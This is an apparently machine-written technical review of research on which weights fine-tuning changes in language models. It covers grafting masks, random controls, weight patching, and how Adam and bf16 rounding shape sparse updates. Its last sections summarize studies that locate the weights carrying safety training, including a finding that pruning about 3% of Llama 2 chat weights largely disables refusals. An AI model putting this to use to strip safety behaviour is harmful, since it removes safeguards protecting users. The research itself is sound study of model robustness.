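Each further set of changes improves the score on QNLI and lowers it on the other two tasks. A large part of the task vector evidently consists of adjustments specific to the training set. These adjustments contribute to the recovery ratio because the test questions come from the same source as the training questions, so a mask with a ratio of 0.91 may contain a better version of the skill than the full task vector. The mask's advantage was smaller or absent where the new data resembled the training data, as with film reviews from two collections.

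### How the result depends on training

Larger training sets required larger masks, but the masks grew proportionally less than the data. With up to 50,000 examples per category, more than ten times as many as before, Panigrahi and colleagues needed masks covering 0.03% of the weights. For the small version of GPT-2, which generates text one word at a time, they needed 0.05%.

The choice of optimizer mattered more. When RoBERTa was fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, no sparse graft performed well. Adam scales each weight's step separately, which tends to spread change over many weights. Adding an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to 0.001 times the sum of the absolute changes in the weights, made sparse grafts work again. With this penalty, a weight moves only if doing so lowers the task loss by more than it raises the penalty.

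Two models can therefore perform a task equally well while only one carries it in a small set of weights. The finding also limits how far the 0.01% figure generalizes, because developers commonly fine-tune language models with Adam or AdamW, without such a penalty.

Panigrahi and colleagues trained one RoBERTa model on eight data sets at once and learned a separate mask for each. The masks overlapped little, though similar tasks shared somewhat more weights. Grafting one task's weights recovered the gain on that task and a few related ones. The weights for MRPC, a paraphrase task, helped with QQP, but those for QQP did not help with MRPC. Combining the masks for a group of tasks retained about 70% of the accuracy gains in that group, and ten more steps of mask training raised this to about 80%.

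Here AdamW also produced small, task-specific masks without an L1 penalty. The researchers speculate that learning several tasks at once encourages a network to keep them separate. In the main version of this experiment, the search started from an empty mask. Starting from the most-moved weights increased the overlap between masks, as expected when all the tasks share a starting set. Low overlap is more informative about the model when the search doesn't start from a shared set of weights.

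Training with the masks also reduced forgetting. A model that learned QNLI, then AG News, then SST-2 in the ordinary way ended with 67.5% on QNLI. When training for each task was restricted to its own mask, excluding any weights that earlier tasks had claimed, the final QNLI score was 86.5%. This required finding the masks beforehand in separate training runs and resetting the other weights to their pre-trained values before each test.

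### Random subsets and redundancy

Random sets of 0.01% of the weights recover nothing, but larger random sets can be very effective. DARE, Yu and colleagues' 2024 merging method, drops entries of the task vector at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Liao and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that useful adaptation can survive severe restrictions on which changes to keep.

The rescaling is easy to follow for a single output. Each changed weight contributes its change times its input, and the contributions add up to the change in the output. Suppose we keep each entry with probability q and divide the survivors by q. With q = 0.1, we drop about nine entries in ten and multiply the rest by ten. The expected change in the output is the same as before. If n weights contribute equally, the typical error relative to the full change is

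√((1 − q) / (q · n))

For q = 0.1, the error is 3% with 10,000 weights and 30% with 100. If a single weight is responsible for the whole change, the output gets ten times the intended change in one case out of ten and none in the others. Random dropping therefore works only when the change is spread across many weights. The error is also larger when the weights' contributions partly cancel, because their total is then small compared with the individual contributions.

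A set of weight changes can be sufficient for a task without being the task's location. Suppose fine-tuning changes 100 weights, each change raises an output by 0.01, and the answer is correct once the output has risen by 0.5. Any 50 of the changes are then sufficient, and reverting any 50 does no harm. There are about 10^29 different sets of 50, and a search for a sufficient set will return one of them. The task isn't located in that set, because the other sets are sufficient too. It would make sense to speak of a location only if one weight alone raised the output by 0.5, so that it was sufficient by itself and random sets without it failed.

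Real networks probably fall between the two cases. Panigrahi and colleagues mention that masks from different training samples of the same task overlap heavily, so their search does not choose arbitrarily among equivalent sets. But all those runs started from the same pre-trained model, which may make some weights easier to use even if others would also work. Wang and colleagues found that each of eight random groups of weights could learn a task almost as well as the whole network, which suggests that many different sets of weights can carry a task.

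In CLIP, Liao and colleagues compared the changes to attention's value and output matrices with a random control. The control kept the same number of changes in each layer, about a sixth of them, chosen at random from all the attention and feed-forward matrices. They repeated the control ten times, without rescaling. The table gives recovery ratios for the loss, where 1 would mean recovering the whole improvement from fine-tuning.

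| Task | Value and output changes | Random changes, average |
|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 0.745 | 0.555 |
| Flowers | 0.629 | 0.344 |
| Satellite images | 0.820 | 0.609 |
| Aircraft | 0.504 | 0.280 |
| Flowers, smaller CLIP | 0.484 | 0.260 |

The value and output changes beat all ten random sets on every task, so the choice of weights matters. But the random sets always recovered more than half as much as the chosen ones. On the charts, the chosen changes had a ratio of 0.745, while the random sets all fell between 0.554 and 0.556. Someone who saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate how special these matrices are.

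A simple estimate explains why a sixth of the changes can recover more than a sixth of the improvement. Keeping a random share q moves each output roughly that fraction of the way to its fine-tuned value. If the loss is a parabola with its minimum at the fine-tuned weights, the remaining distance is 1 − q and the recovery ratio is

1 − (1 − q)²

For q = 1/6, the formula gives 0.31, close to the results for aircraft and flowers. Charts and satellite images recover more, so the first part of the change must help even more there than a parabola predicts. For q = 0.01, the formula gives 0.02, which fits the near-total failure of Panigrahi and colleagues' random masks. Their failure therefore doesn't conflict with the success of larger random sets.

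Liao and colleagues chose the value and output matrices for their role in the network, without looking at how far the weights had moved. On the charts, these matrices changed by about the same proportion of their size as the feed-forward matrices, so their advantage there probably doesn't come from unusually large changes. Some doubt remains because the control matches the number of weights in each layer but not the size of their changes.

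The study also shows that the result of a test of necessity can depend on the choice of measurement. On the charts, reverting the value and output changes did not lower accuracy and hardly moved the loss. But it reduced the average margin, the score of the correct answer minus the highest score among the wrong ones, from 7.6 to 6.1. The changes had made the model more certain of answers that it would have got right without them. Accuracy doesn't measure this because it depends only on which answer scores highest. Reverting these changes reduced the margin on all five tasks.

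Before running the experiments, the researchers predicted that the value and output changes would recover at most a quarter of the accuracy gain, but the changes recovered between 43% and 87%. The researchers also predicted a small loss of accuracy in the reverting test, and that prediction was correct more often.

Other methods, such as Localize-and-Stitch (He et al., 2024), search for small useful parts of a task vector to combine several models. Any small set of weights that is sufficient for the task will work for merging, since the aim is to avoid collisions between tasks. Finding such a set is a more modest goal than showing where fine-tuning stored the task.

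### Large weight changes and changed activations

Another approach is to look for the parts of a network that respond differently after training. In *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with looking at weights in Qwen2.5-7B. They fed the same questions to a version specialized in mathematics and to the general instruction-following version. For each output channel (one output of one weight matrix), they measured the average absolute difference in activation between the two models and how much the weights feeding that channel differed. They then took the top 1% of channels, about 17,500, on each measure.

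The two lists shared few channels. Between 3.8% and 5.6% appeared in both, depending on the language and subject of the questions, compared with 1% expected by chance. Jin and colleagues suggest that activations can identify parameters important for an ability even if fine-tuning did not train them much.

There is a simpler explanation for part of the mismatch. A channel's output is the product of its weights w and its input x. If the weights differ by Δw and the input by Δx, the output differs by

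Δw · x + (w + Δw) · Δx

The second term can be large even if the channel's own weights are identical in both models, because the channel can pass on or amplify changes from earlier layers. Activations also differ in scale, so a channel with large values everywhere can reach the top of the list through a small relative change. Low overlap therefore shows that the two methods measure different things, but not which one finds the learned changes.

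The channels selected by activation depend far more on the language of the questions than on the subject, although one of the models is a specialist in mathematics. The lists for mathematics and science shared 81% of their channels when the questions were in Arabic and 68% when they were in English, but the lists for mathematics in the two languages shared only 25%. In addition, the weight comparison is between two fine-tuned models, so a large difference may come from the general model's training.

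Locating a behaviour through activations is also different from knowing which weights to edit. Causal tracing, a common technique, restores selected activations in a disrupted run of the model to see which ones bring back the right answer. Liao and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that localizing a behaviour successfully in this way does not necessarily predict success in editing it.

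### Weight patching

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared activations and weights by the same measure. They copied the fine-tuned weights of one attention head or neuron at a time from an instruction-following Llama model into its base version, a form of grafting applied to small components. In a parallel test, they copied only the component's activation.

The researchers measured each component's effect along a direction in the model's internal representations. To find this direction, they ran the fine-tuned model on prompts with and without an instruction, such as to answer entirely in capital letters, and averaged the difference in the representations at a middle-to-late layer. They then measured the gap between the base and fine-tuned models along this direction. A component's score is the share of that gap that copying the component closes. This internal measure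 can detect effects too small to change the model's answers, but it depends on a reliable direction, and the researchers found sufficiently reliable directions for only six kinds of instruction.

For the capital-letters instruction, copying activations identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the heads severely damaged the behaviour, and disabling the early neurons damaged it too. Restoring the heads in the base model brought back little of the behaviour, while restoring the early neurons brought back much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons are candidates for where training stored the behaviour, and that the heads collect and pass on a signal from elsewhere.

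The restoration results are the stronger evidence for this, because disabling a component also removes whatever it learned in pre-training. When the researchers traced which neurons supply the important heads, about 35% on average matched those that weight patching had found, which is consistent with this. Disabling a fairly small set of neurons could make the behaviour collapse abruptly, although no single neuron was responsible for it. Scores that test one component at a time can easily underestimate such a group.

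The neurons were partly specific to each instruction. Restoring the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction usually helped most with that instruction and somewhat with others. Feed-forward weights had changed more on average than attention weights, so in this case a simple difference score would identify the right type of component, though this is a much weaker result than identifying the right neurons.

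Testing every neuron separately took about 25 hours for a model with 3 billion weights and 20 days for one with 13 billion. Sun and colleagues therefore also used a shortcut, which adds up over a component's weights the products

τ · ∂F/∂w

where F is the similarity to the instruction direction and the slope comes from the base model. Apart from the sign, which differs because F should rise and a loss should fall, this is the same product that guides a learned grafting mask in its first step. It is a difference score with a gradient attached, and it took less than 30 seconds even for the largest model.

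The shortcut was only moderately accurate. It found about two thirds of the top 20 heads at every model size. Of the top 1,000 neurons, it found 80% in the smallest model, 53% in the one with 8 billion weights and 49% in the largest. For many neurons, the actual changes are apparently too large for a slope to predict their effect. A score that combines a change with its estimated effect on the behaviour is still clearly more useful than the size of the change alone, because it can separate helpful changes from harmful or irrelevant ones. Researchers can use it to list candidates and then test those by actual grafting.

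### Concentrating a behaviour on purpose

If fine-tuning spreads a behaviour over many weights, a mask may not be able to isolate it afterwards. *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026) compared masking a finished task vector with training the mask and the weights together. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the desired answers.) The masks select whole rows and columns, and a weight keeps its change only if both its row and its column are selected. A penalty favours switching off as many changes as possible, within a limit on how much the task loss may rise.

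The direct comparison used one model, an 8-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to decline harmful requests.

| Method | Share of changes switched off | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| All changes kept | 0% | 100.0% |
| Mask only, trained on example answers | 28.4% | 99.0% |
| Mask only, trained to imitate the fine-tuned model | 33.7% | 98.0% |
| Mask and weights trained together | 81.4% | 96.5% |

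The original model refused 47.5% of the requests, so the recovery ratios for the three masks are 0.98, 0.96 and 0.93. Training the weights along with the mask more than doubled the share of changes that the mask could remove, but slightly reduced refusals. If the weights continue to train, the remaining ones can compensate for the removed changes, which is impossible when the weights are fixed.

The contrast with the grafts of 0.01% is large, but the two studies differ in almost every respect. RoBERTa chose among a few possible answers, while these models write text. Lin and colleagues select entire rows and columns, so useless changes stay if they share a row and a column with useful ones. They also stop as soon as the loss exceeds its limit or progress stalls, so a smaller mask may exist. The comparison does show that the same behaviour can occupy a large or a small part of the same network,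 depending on training.

Mask size is also a doubtful measure of a behaviour's complexity. Lin and colleagues found the lowest sparsity, 30% to 55%, for a Shakespearean writing style, and concluded that style needs broader support in the network. The masked models also lost a good part of the style. But in Vicuna-7B, a mask for always answering "I don't know" could switch off only 38% of the changes, while a mask for refusing harmful requests, surely the more complicated behaviour, could switch off 84%. The limits on the loss differed between tasks and models, so some of the differences in sparsity may come from these settings.

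Lin and colleagues describe the remaining changes as necessary by construction, because every weight outside the mask has its original value. The changes are necessary as a set, since reverting all of them restores the original model, but this doesn't show that each one is necessary. The same argument would apply to the complete task vector of any fine-tuned model.

Researchers can also check the scores themselves by deliberately placing information in known weights. Chang and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea in 2023, testing whether a method for finding information picks out the weights where they planted it. The test is almost trivial for a score based on absolute change if the original checkpoint is available, because only the planted weights have changed. It is harder for scores that use activations or gradients from the finished model alone. The unmasked product of weight and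 gradient can also fail by giving a high score to a frozen weight with a large gradient.

A method that finds planted information may still fail after ordinary fine-tuning, where every weight may change, many of the changes have overlapping effects, and no one knows in advance which weights carry the task. A planted test can show that a method is bad, but a method that passes still needs to be checked with grafting and matched random controls.

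### Importance that shifts during training

A weight's importance can change as a model learns, though most of these tests treat it as fixed. In *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) tracked importance in LLaMA-3-8B while the model learned mathematics, logic, programming, instruction following and conversation in successive stages. Their score is a running average of each weight's squared gradient, adjusted for differences between layers. Every 500 steps, the method selects the highest-scoring 1% of weights and protects them from further updates.

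The overlap between the current and the initial selection was 78.3% a quarter of the way through training and 44.7% by the end. This overlap is a Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared weights by the number that appear in either selection. For two selections of equal size, an index of 44.7% means that 38% of the initially selected weights had been replaced, whereas the paper states that more than half had been.

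Some of it also comes from the experiment's design. The selection changed noticeably whenever a new task began, so the figures combine changes in importance within a task with changes from switching tasks. Selections in the upper layers, close to the output, changed faster than those in the lower layers.

Updating the selection of protected weights had a modest practical benefit. On a combined scale from 0 to 10, ordinary fine-tuning scored 7.32, protecting a fixed selection scored 7.82, and updating the selection scored 7.98. Both protection methods used the same adjustment for layers. Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning therefore came from protecting a reasonable set of weights rather than from updating that set.

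The drift matters for scores that rely on gradients from one part of training. Fast Fisher Grafting, for example, estimates curvature from Adam's running average, which mainly reflects the most recent steps. If a model learns the format of its answers early and the harder parts of the task later, the weights that encode the format may have small gradients by the end of training. A score based on those gradients might miss these weights, but reverting them would show that the model still needs them.

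## How do the optimizer and the number format shape which weights move?

Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or its close variant AdamW and publish the weights as 16-bit numbers. Adam largely determines how far each weight moves, and rounding to 16 bits determines whether that movement appears in the published checkpoint. A weight's difference score can therefore be high or low for reasons unrelated to the task.

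### How Adam sets the size of a step

Plain gradient descent moves a weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam instead keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient G and one of its square:

m = β1 · m + (1 − β1) · G

v = β2 · v + (1 − β2) · G²

It then changes the weight by

−η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, β1 and β2 set how slowly the averages forget old gradients, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (Early in training, Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero.) If the gradient is the same at every step, m equals G and √v equals its absolute value. The size of the gradient cancels out, and the weight moves by η each time. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero while v does not, so the weight hardly moves.

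The table shows how far three weights move in 100 steps, with a learning rate of 0.001 for both methods.

| Gradient | Distance with gradient descent | Distance with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 at every step | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 at every step | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Alternates between 1.0 and −1.0 | 0 | About 0 |

Adam can move two weights equally far even if one's gradient is a thousandth the size of the other's. The fall in loss is roughly the gradient times the distance, so moving the weight with the smaller gradient lowers the loss by only a thousandth as much. With gradient descent and steady gradients, weights that move further also lower the loss more, but with Adam, absolute change mostly reflects how consistently the gradient pointed one way. This may be why Panigrahi and colleagues found no good sparse graft after training on a single task with AdamW.

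Adam also limits how far a weight can move in one step. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) prove in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that, with the settings common for large language models (β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.95), no step exceeds about 1.4 times the learning rate, however large the gradient. Steps can be much shorter when gradients fluctuate.

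### When Adam trains the movement scores

Microsoft's documentation describes the usual movement score, but its code trains the scores with a separate Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.01. Each weight-gradient product therefore serves only as a gradient for Adam, whose normalization largely cancels out the product's size.

Weights A and B in the earlier table both rose by 0.10, but the plain sum gives A a score 5.5 times as high as B's. If both have steady gradients, Adam raises each score by 0.01 or slightly more per step, and A's lead disappears. Under Adam, the score reflects how consistently training pushed the weight away from zero, so the squared-magnitude formula no longer predicts it. Because Adam averages over past steps, a score also keeps changing for a while after its products have dropped to zero.

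Microsoft's code is a reimplementation, so it isn't evidence of how Sanh and colleagues computed their published scores. Researchers who want the plain sum should add up the products separately.

### How bfloat16 hides small changes

The 16-bit format bfloat16 (bf16) has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the number. The computer rounds each result to the nearest of these values, so a weight stays the same if an update is smaller than half the gap.

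| Weight | Gap to the next larger value | Half the gap | Effect of adding 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0039 | 0.0020 | None |
| 0.01 | 0.00006 | 0.00003 | Rises by 0.00012 |

The same update can change a small weight and leave a large one unchanged. According to Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, rounding always erases an update smaller than 1/512 of the weight and erases some updates of up to 1/256.

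If fine-tuning moves all weights by similar amounts, the stored differences will be concentrated in small weights. But rounding forces large weights that do change to change by more. A weight just above 0.5 can't change by less than 0.0039, which is 64 times the smallest possible change for a weight of 0.01. Counting changed weights therefore overrepresents small weights, while ranking the changed ones by absolute change can place large weights too high.

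### Training with and without a 32-bit copy

Training software often keeps a separate 32-bit master copy of the weights. It adds each update to this copy and rounds the result to bf16 only for the calculations in the network. Small updates can then add up until the rounded value changes. With steps of 0.000003 in the same direction, the rounded value of a weight of 0.01 changes after about 10 steps, while that of a weight of 0.5 needs about 650 to increase.

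Miahi and Belilovsky measured this in five models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were non-zero, but about 99% of the rounded weights did not change. The median weight magnitude in these models is between 0.010 and 0.018, so a single step at the study's learning rate of 0.000003 is usually too small to change the rounded weight.

Without a master copy, rounding permanently discards the small updates. Singh examined 12 open codebases for training models that control robots from images and instructions. In nine of them, a default or documented recipe trained bf16 weights without a master copy, although five of the nine trained only small added matrices. Singh then fine-tuned two robot models with and without the copy. Without it, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights at every check.

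Some of these updates mattered. In the larger model, π0.5, keeping the copy raised success on a set of robot tasks from 89.0% to 97.7%. At a tenth of the learning rate, keeping the copy raised success from 5.1% to 80.9%, although both versions were undertrained. The training loss fell in every case, so it was a poor indicator of the problem.

A zero in the task vector can therefore have two explanations. With a 32-bit master copy, the weight may have moved by an amount too small to show in the published checkpoint, though the master copy still contains the change. Without one, the weight stayed where it was, perhaps despite a steady gradient throughout training. The learning rate also complicates comparisons, because training directly in bf16 needs a higher one to make up for the lost updates, according to *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026).

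### Reinforcement learning leaves most stored weights unchanged

In reinforcement learning, a language model typically writes its own answers, a reward measures how good they are, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared checkpoints from before and after this training across seven algorithms and ten models, including methods such as DPO, which can learn from fixed pairs of better and worse answers.

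Reinforcement learning changed only about 5% to 30% of the stored weights, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, changed 85% to 94%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had changed only 14% of its weights after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The changed weights were spread over nearly all layers and matrices, except for the normalization weights, which hardly changed. Rounding may explain this, because these weights are often near 1, where a total change of less than about 0.002 is rounded away.

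Reinforcement learning also moves the weights much less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method on the same data. The task vector from supervised fine-tuning had a norm of 15 to 20 in most layers, while the one from reinforcement learning stayed below 1. Overall, the supervised norm was about 30 times larger. Each layer has more than 200 million weights, so the typical change per weight was about 0.001 for supervised fine-tuning and less than 0.00007 for reinforcement learning. For a weight of 0.01, the rounding threshold is 0.00003. The typical change from supervised fine-tuning is far above that, but the one from reinforcement learning is close enough that many changes could fall below the threshold. The difference in size alone could therefore produce much of the difference in update sparsity.

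Mukherjee and colleagues also reran the training with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. Average test scores rose slightly, from 40.3 to 41.9 for DPO and from 69.8 to 72.2 for PRIME, another reinforcement-learning method. The two versions of each model agreed on every weight to within 0.0001, which they take as evidence that the restricted training recovers nearly the same model. This agreement is weak evidence if most of the original changes were smaller than 0.0001. The test scores are better evidence that the frozen weights did not need to change.

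### Why do so many weights stay the same?

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training data that resembles what the model already writes. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7%. Removing a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged, compared with 69.8%). But some of these figures come from public checkpoints, whose learning rates and training lengths may also have differed.

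Miahi and Belilovsky instead attribute the sparsity to rounding combined with small learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.000003, a single full-sized Adam step is usually too small to change a weight above about 0.0008, and 95% to 98% of the weights in their models are larger than that. Learning rates above about 0.000005 made training unstable, so reinforcement learning has to use rates at which rounding cancels most individual steps. This explains the sparsity of one step better than the sparsity of a whole run, because a master copy of the weights lets many small steps add up.

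In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the pre-trained weights steer the updates and that rounding only makes this bias visible. In their account, each step can change the model's outputs only slightly, and the structure of the pre-trained matrices steers the update away from their dominant directions. Rounding to bf16 then hides tiny changes elsewhere. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, as one would expect if rounding had been hiding small updates.

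Zhu and colleagues add that rounding can't be the whole explanation. Their stronger evidence is that separate runs change many of the same positions. They also point out that their training software accumulates updates in a 32-bit master copy, which preserves small changes during training. That argument is weak on its own, because rounding hides those changes again when the developer saves the checkpoint in bf16.

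Zhu and colleagues also criticize Mukherjee and colleagues for counting changes with a fixed threshold of 0.00001, which can miss real changes in very small weights. They instead use a threshold proportional to each weight. By this measure, between 36% and 92% of weights stay unchanged in reinforcement learning, and between 0.6% and 18.8% in supervised fine-tuning. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, they report 54% unchanged, while *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 77% with the fixed threshold. The difference in thresholds probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the fixed threshold can miss changes only in weights below about 0.002, and about 95% of the weights in the related Qwen2.5-1.5B are larger than 0.0016. The two studies may also have counted different parts of the model.

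The choice of optimizer makes an even larger difference. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 and Llama models by reinforcement learning with several optimizers. The results below are for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with answers of up to 8,000 tokens (pieces of text).

| Optimizer | Stored weights changed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 8.7% | 69.5 |
| RMSProp | 13.5% | 71.1 |
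| Plain gradient descent | 0.01% | 70.0 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.01% | 67.3 |

RMSProp and AdamW divide by √v, while the other two optimizers do not. The researchers conjecture that this division lifts small updates above the rounding threshold. Plain gradient descent reached about the same score as AdamW while changing roughly a thousandth as many stored weights. Most of AdamW's changes are therefore unnecessary to reach that score, but this doesn't show which of them the AdamW model's score depends on.

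In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues compared each new gradient with Adam's running average of past gradients. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning but −0.007 in reinforcement learning, where successive gradients evidently had little direction in common. This may help connect these explanations, because Adam's steps shrink when gradients are inconsistent, not merely when they are small.

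If a weight's gradients are pure noise, its movements over 400 steps mostly cancel, typically leaving it about √400 = 20 learning rates from where it started. At a learning rate of 0.000003, that is 0.00006, compared with 0.0012 for a perfectly steady gradient. These distances are close to the typical changes of less than 0.00007 and about 0.001 calculated above, although those come from different training runs. Much of the visible change after reinforcement learning could therefore be noise that crossed the rounding threshold in small weights.

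Real training does have structure as well. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, measured how strongly each weight of Qwen3-1.7B affects the probabilities of the model's own answers. This quantity, the Fisher information F, depends on the pre-trained model and the prompts but not on the reward. They prove that the expected gradient satisfies

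|g| ≤ s · √F

where s depends on the training signal and is the same for every weight. A weight with low Fisher information therefore can't have a large expected gradient unless s is large.

In one experiment, the top 1% of weights by Fisher information contained 47% of the top 1% by gradient size, compared with 1% expected by chance. Training only the top 0.1% gave 85% of the improvement from training all the weights, and random sets of the same size did much worse. So the pre-trained model affects which weights are effective to train.

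This result seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning favours directions of low curvature, because Fisher information is itself a measure of curvature. Adam may explain part of the discrepancy, since sensitive weights can have the largest gradients without moving the furthest. The weights that visibly change are therefore not necessarily the ones where learning is most effective.

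### Same positions, different directions

Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that two DPO runs with different random seeds each changed 36.7% of the weights. Of the weights changed in one run, 60.5% also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and training methods. In one matrix, the Jaccard index of the changed weights was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. If the runs changed equal numbers of weights, two runs shared about 73% of their changed weights, compared with 60% by chance.

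These chance figures assume that all weights are equally likely to change, but rounding makes visible changes more likely in small weights. Suppose half of a model's weights are small and half are large, and noise visibly changes 60% of the small ones and 10% of the large ones. Each run then changes 35% of all weights. Two independent runs share 0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 18.5% of all weights, which is 53% of the weights each run changed. This overlap is well above the 35% expected if all weights were equally likely to change, although neither run has learned anything. A fairer control would choose random weights of the same sizes as the changed ones.

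Zhu and colleagues tested their explanation by rotating the pre-trained matrices without changing the model's outputs. The overlap disappeared, which they interpret as evidence that the structure of the matrices steers the updates. But a rotation mixes the weights, so it also changes which positions hold small numbers. The overlap would therefore also disappear if rounding had caused it.

Wu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about overlap. They compared the task vectors of two reinforcement-learning models with the same base and found them nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity close to 0) in every layer. They describe the runs as finding different shortcuts. In their tests, merging such models lowered accuracy, whereas merging models from supervised fine-tuning raised it.

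The findings are compatible because overlap measures only which weights changed, while cosine similarity also depends on the sign and size of each change. If one run changes four weights by (+1, +1, −1, −1) and another by (+1, −1, +1, −1), the overlap is 100% but the cosine similarity is 0. Noise in small weights would similarly lead two runs to change many of the same weights, but with unrelated signs.

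However, a similarity near 0 doesn't rule out a shared skill. If a component common to both runs makes up a tenth of each vector's length and the rest is unrelated, the similarity is only 0.01. Wu and colleagues' result also doesn't isolate the effect of the random seed, because they compared public models with different training recipes.

### Small changes can still be important

Yuan and colleagues warn against treating the smaller reinforcement-learning vector as less important, citing Zhu and colleagues' evidence that reinforcement-learning updates have a different geometry. The performance gains from reinforcement learning are more direct evidence that the vector matters, because these small changes are the only difference between the models before and after that stage.

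The size gap also makes a checkpoint from between the two stages more important. Without one, a ranking by absolute change mostly reflects supervised fine-tuning.

Yuan and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning and supervised vectors had opposite signs for 44.9% of the weights, close to the 50% expected for unrelated vectors. They then kept only the largest 10% of the reinforcement-learning changes. Of these, 48.3% conflicted with the full supervised vector, but only 7.1% did after they also set all but the largest 10% of the supervised changes to zero. They conclude that many conflicts come from small changes, but this second cut also pairs most of the remaining reinforcement-learning changes with zeros, which can't conflict. If the positions of the largest changes in the two vectors were unrelated, this alone would reduce the conflict rate to about 4.8%.

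### How to separate the task from the training setup

Repeating the fine-tuning with different random seeds shows which changes recur. Agreement in sign is weak evidence by itself, because even if the signs were random, all five runs would match for one weight in 16, or about 62 million weights in a model with a billion weights. Averaging the five task vectors is more informative, since it preserves consistent changes while reducing independent noise by a factor of about 2.2.

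Repeating the fine-tuning with a second optimizer can show whether a weight's high score depends on Adam's scaling. Plain gradient descent is a practical choice for reinforcement learning, because it performed about as well as AdamW in the experiments above. It usually does worse in supervised fine-tuning of large language models, so a difference between the two task vectors there may only reflect a less successful run.

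Researchers who control the training can save the 32-bit master weights before and after fine-tuning and compute the scores from those. Researchers who have only bf16 checkpoints can estimate the effect of rounding by adding random changes of a realistic size to the starting weights and rounding the result to bf16. This shows how many small and large weights would appear to change without any learning.

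Finally, researchers can fine-tune another copy of the starting model on unrelated data, with the same optimizer, learning rate and number of steps. High scores in both runs probably reflect the starting model or the training setup more than the task. Many weights may score highly in both. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained one model on mathematics answers and another on general preference data, 67% of the weights that changed in the mathematics run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Some of these shared changes may still be useful, for example if both data sets teach the same answer format, so it is better to test them by reverting or grafting than to discard them.

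## Do the scores find the weights that carry safety training?

Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. To show that a particular set of weights carries this behaviour, a researcher has to undo training's changes to those weights and find that the model stops declining such requests. The edit must harm general ability much less, because a model too damaged to write a sentence also stops declining requests. The same edit to a matched random set of weights must leave the refusals mostly intact.

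Researchers have used pruning scores, the main directions of the task vector, and agreement in sign to look for the weights that carry safety training. None of these studies uses the signed movement score, so we have to infer from its formula how it would rank the changes that safety training makes.

### Weights that refusals depend on

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched for safety-related weights in the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights. They call single weights "neurons", though the word usually means a unit with many weights. They scored each weight in two ways, using examples in which the model declines a harmful request. SNIP multiplies a weight by its gradient and averages the absolute value of the product over the examples. Wanda multiplies a weight's magnitude by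 the size of its inputs, here measured over the words of the responses. Both scores measure how much refusals depend on a weight. They can't show whether safety training changed it, because neither uses the model's weights from before that training.

The top-scoring weights also supported general ability. Removing them cut average accuracy on six general tests from 58% to about 35%. Wei and colleagues therefore scored the weights again on ordinary instructions and excluded those that also ranked highly on this second scoring, which left about 3% of all weights. Removing that 3% largely disabled the refusals but only mildly reduced general ability.

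There is less evidence from random controls. Wei and colleagues report random removal only as a comparison for the opposite experiment, which removed the weights with the lowest safety scores. Removing a random 10% of the weights lowered general accuracy to below 50% and noticeably weakened refusals, while removing the lowest-scoring weights kept accuracy above 50% and made refusals slightly more robust. The ranking is clearly informative, but random damage also weakens refusals. Removing a random 3% would have shown how much of the main result comes from damage alone. The safety test also counts any response without a typical refusal phrase as a failure, even if the response is incoherent rather than harmful.

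The study also includes a warning about using activations to locate the weights behind refusals: an attention head can carry information about harm without having much to do with the decision to refuse. In more than half of the heads, a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. But ranking heads by this accuracy was worse than the subtraction method at finding the weights that refusals specifically depend on.

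### Freezing the weights does not preserve the behaviour

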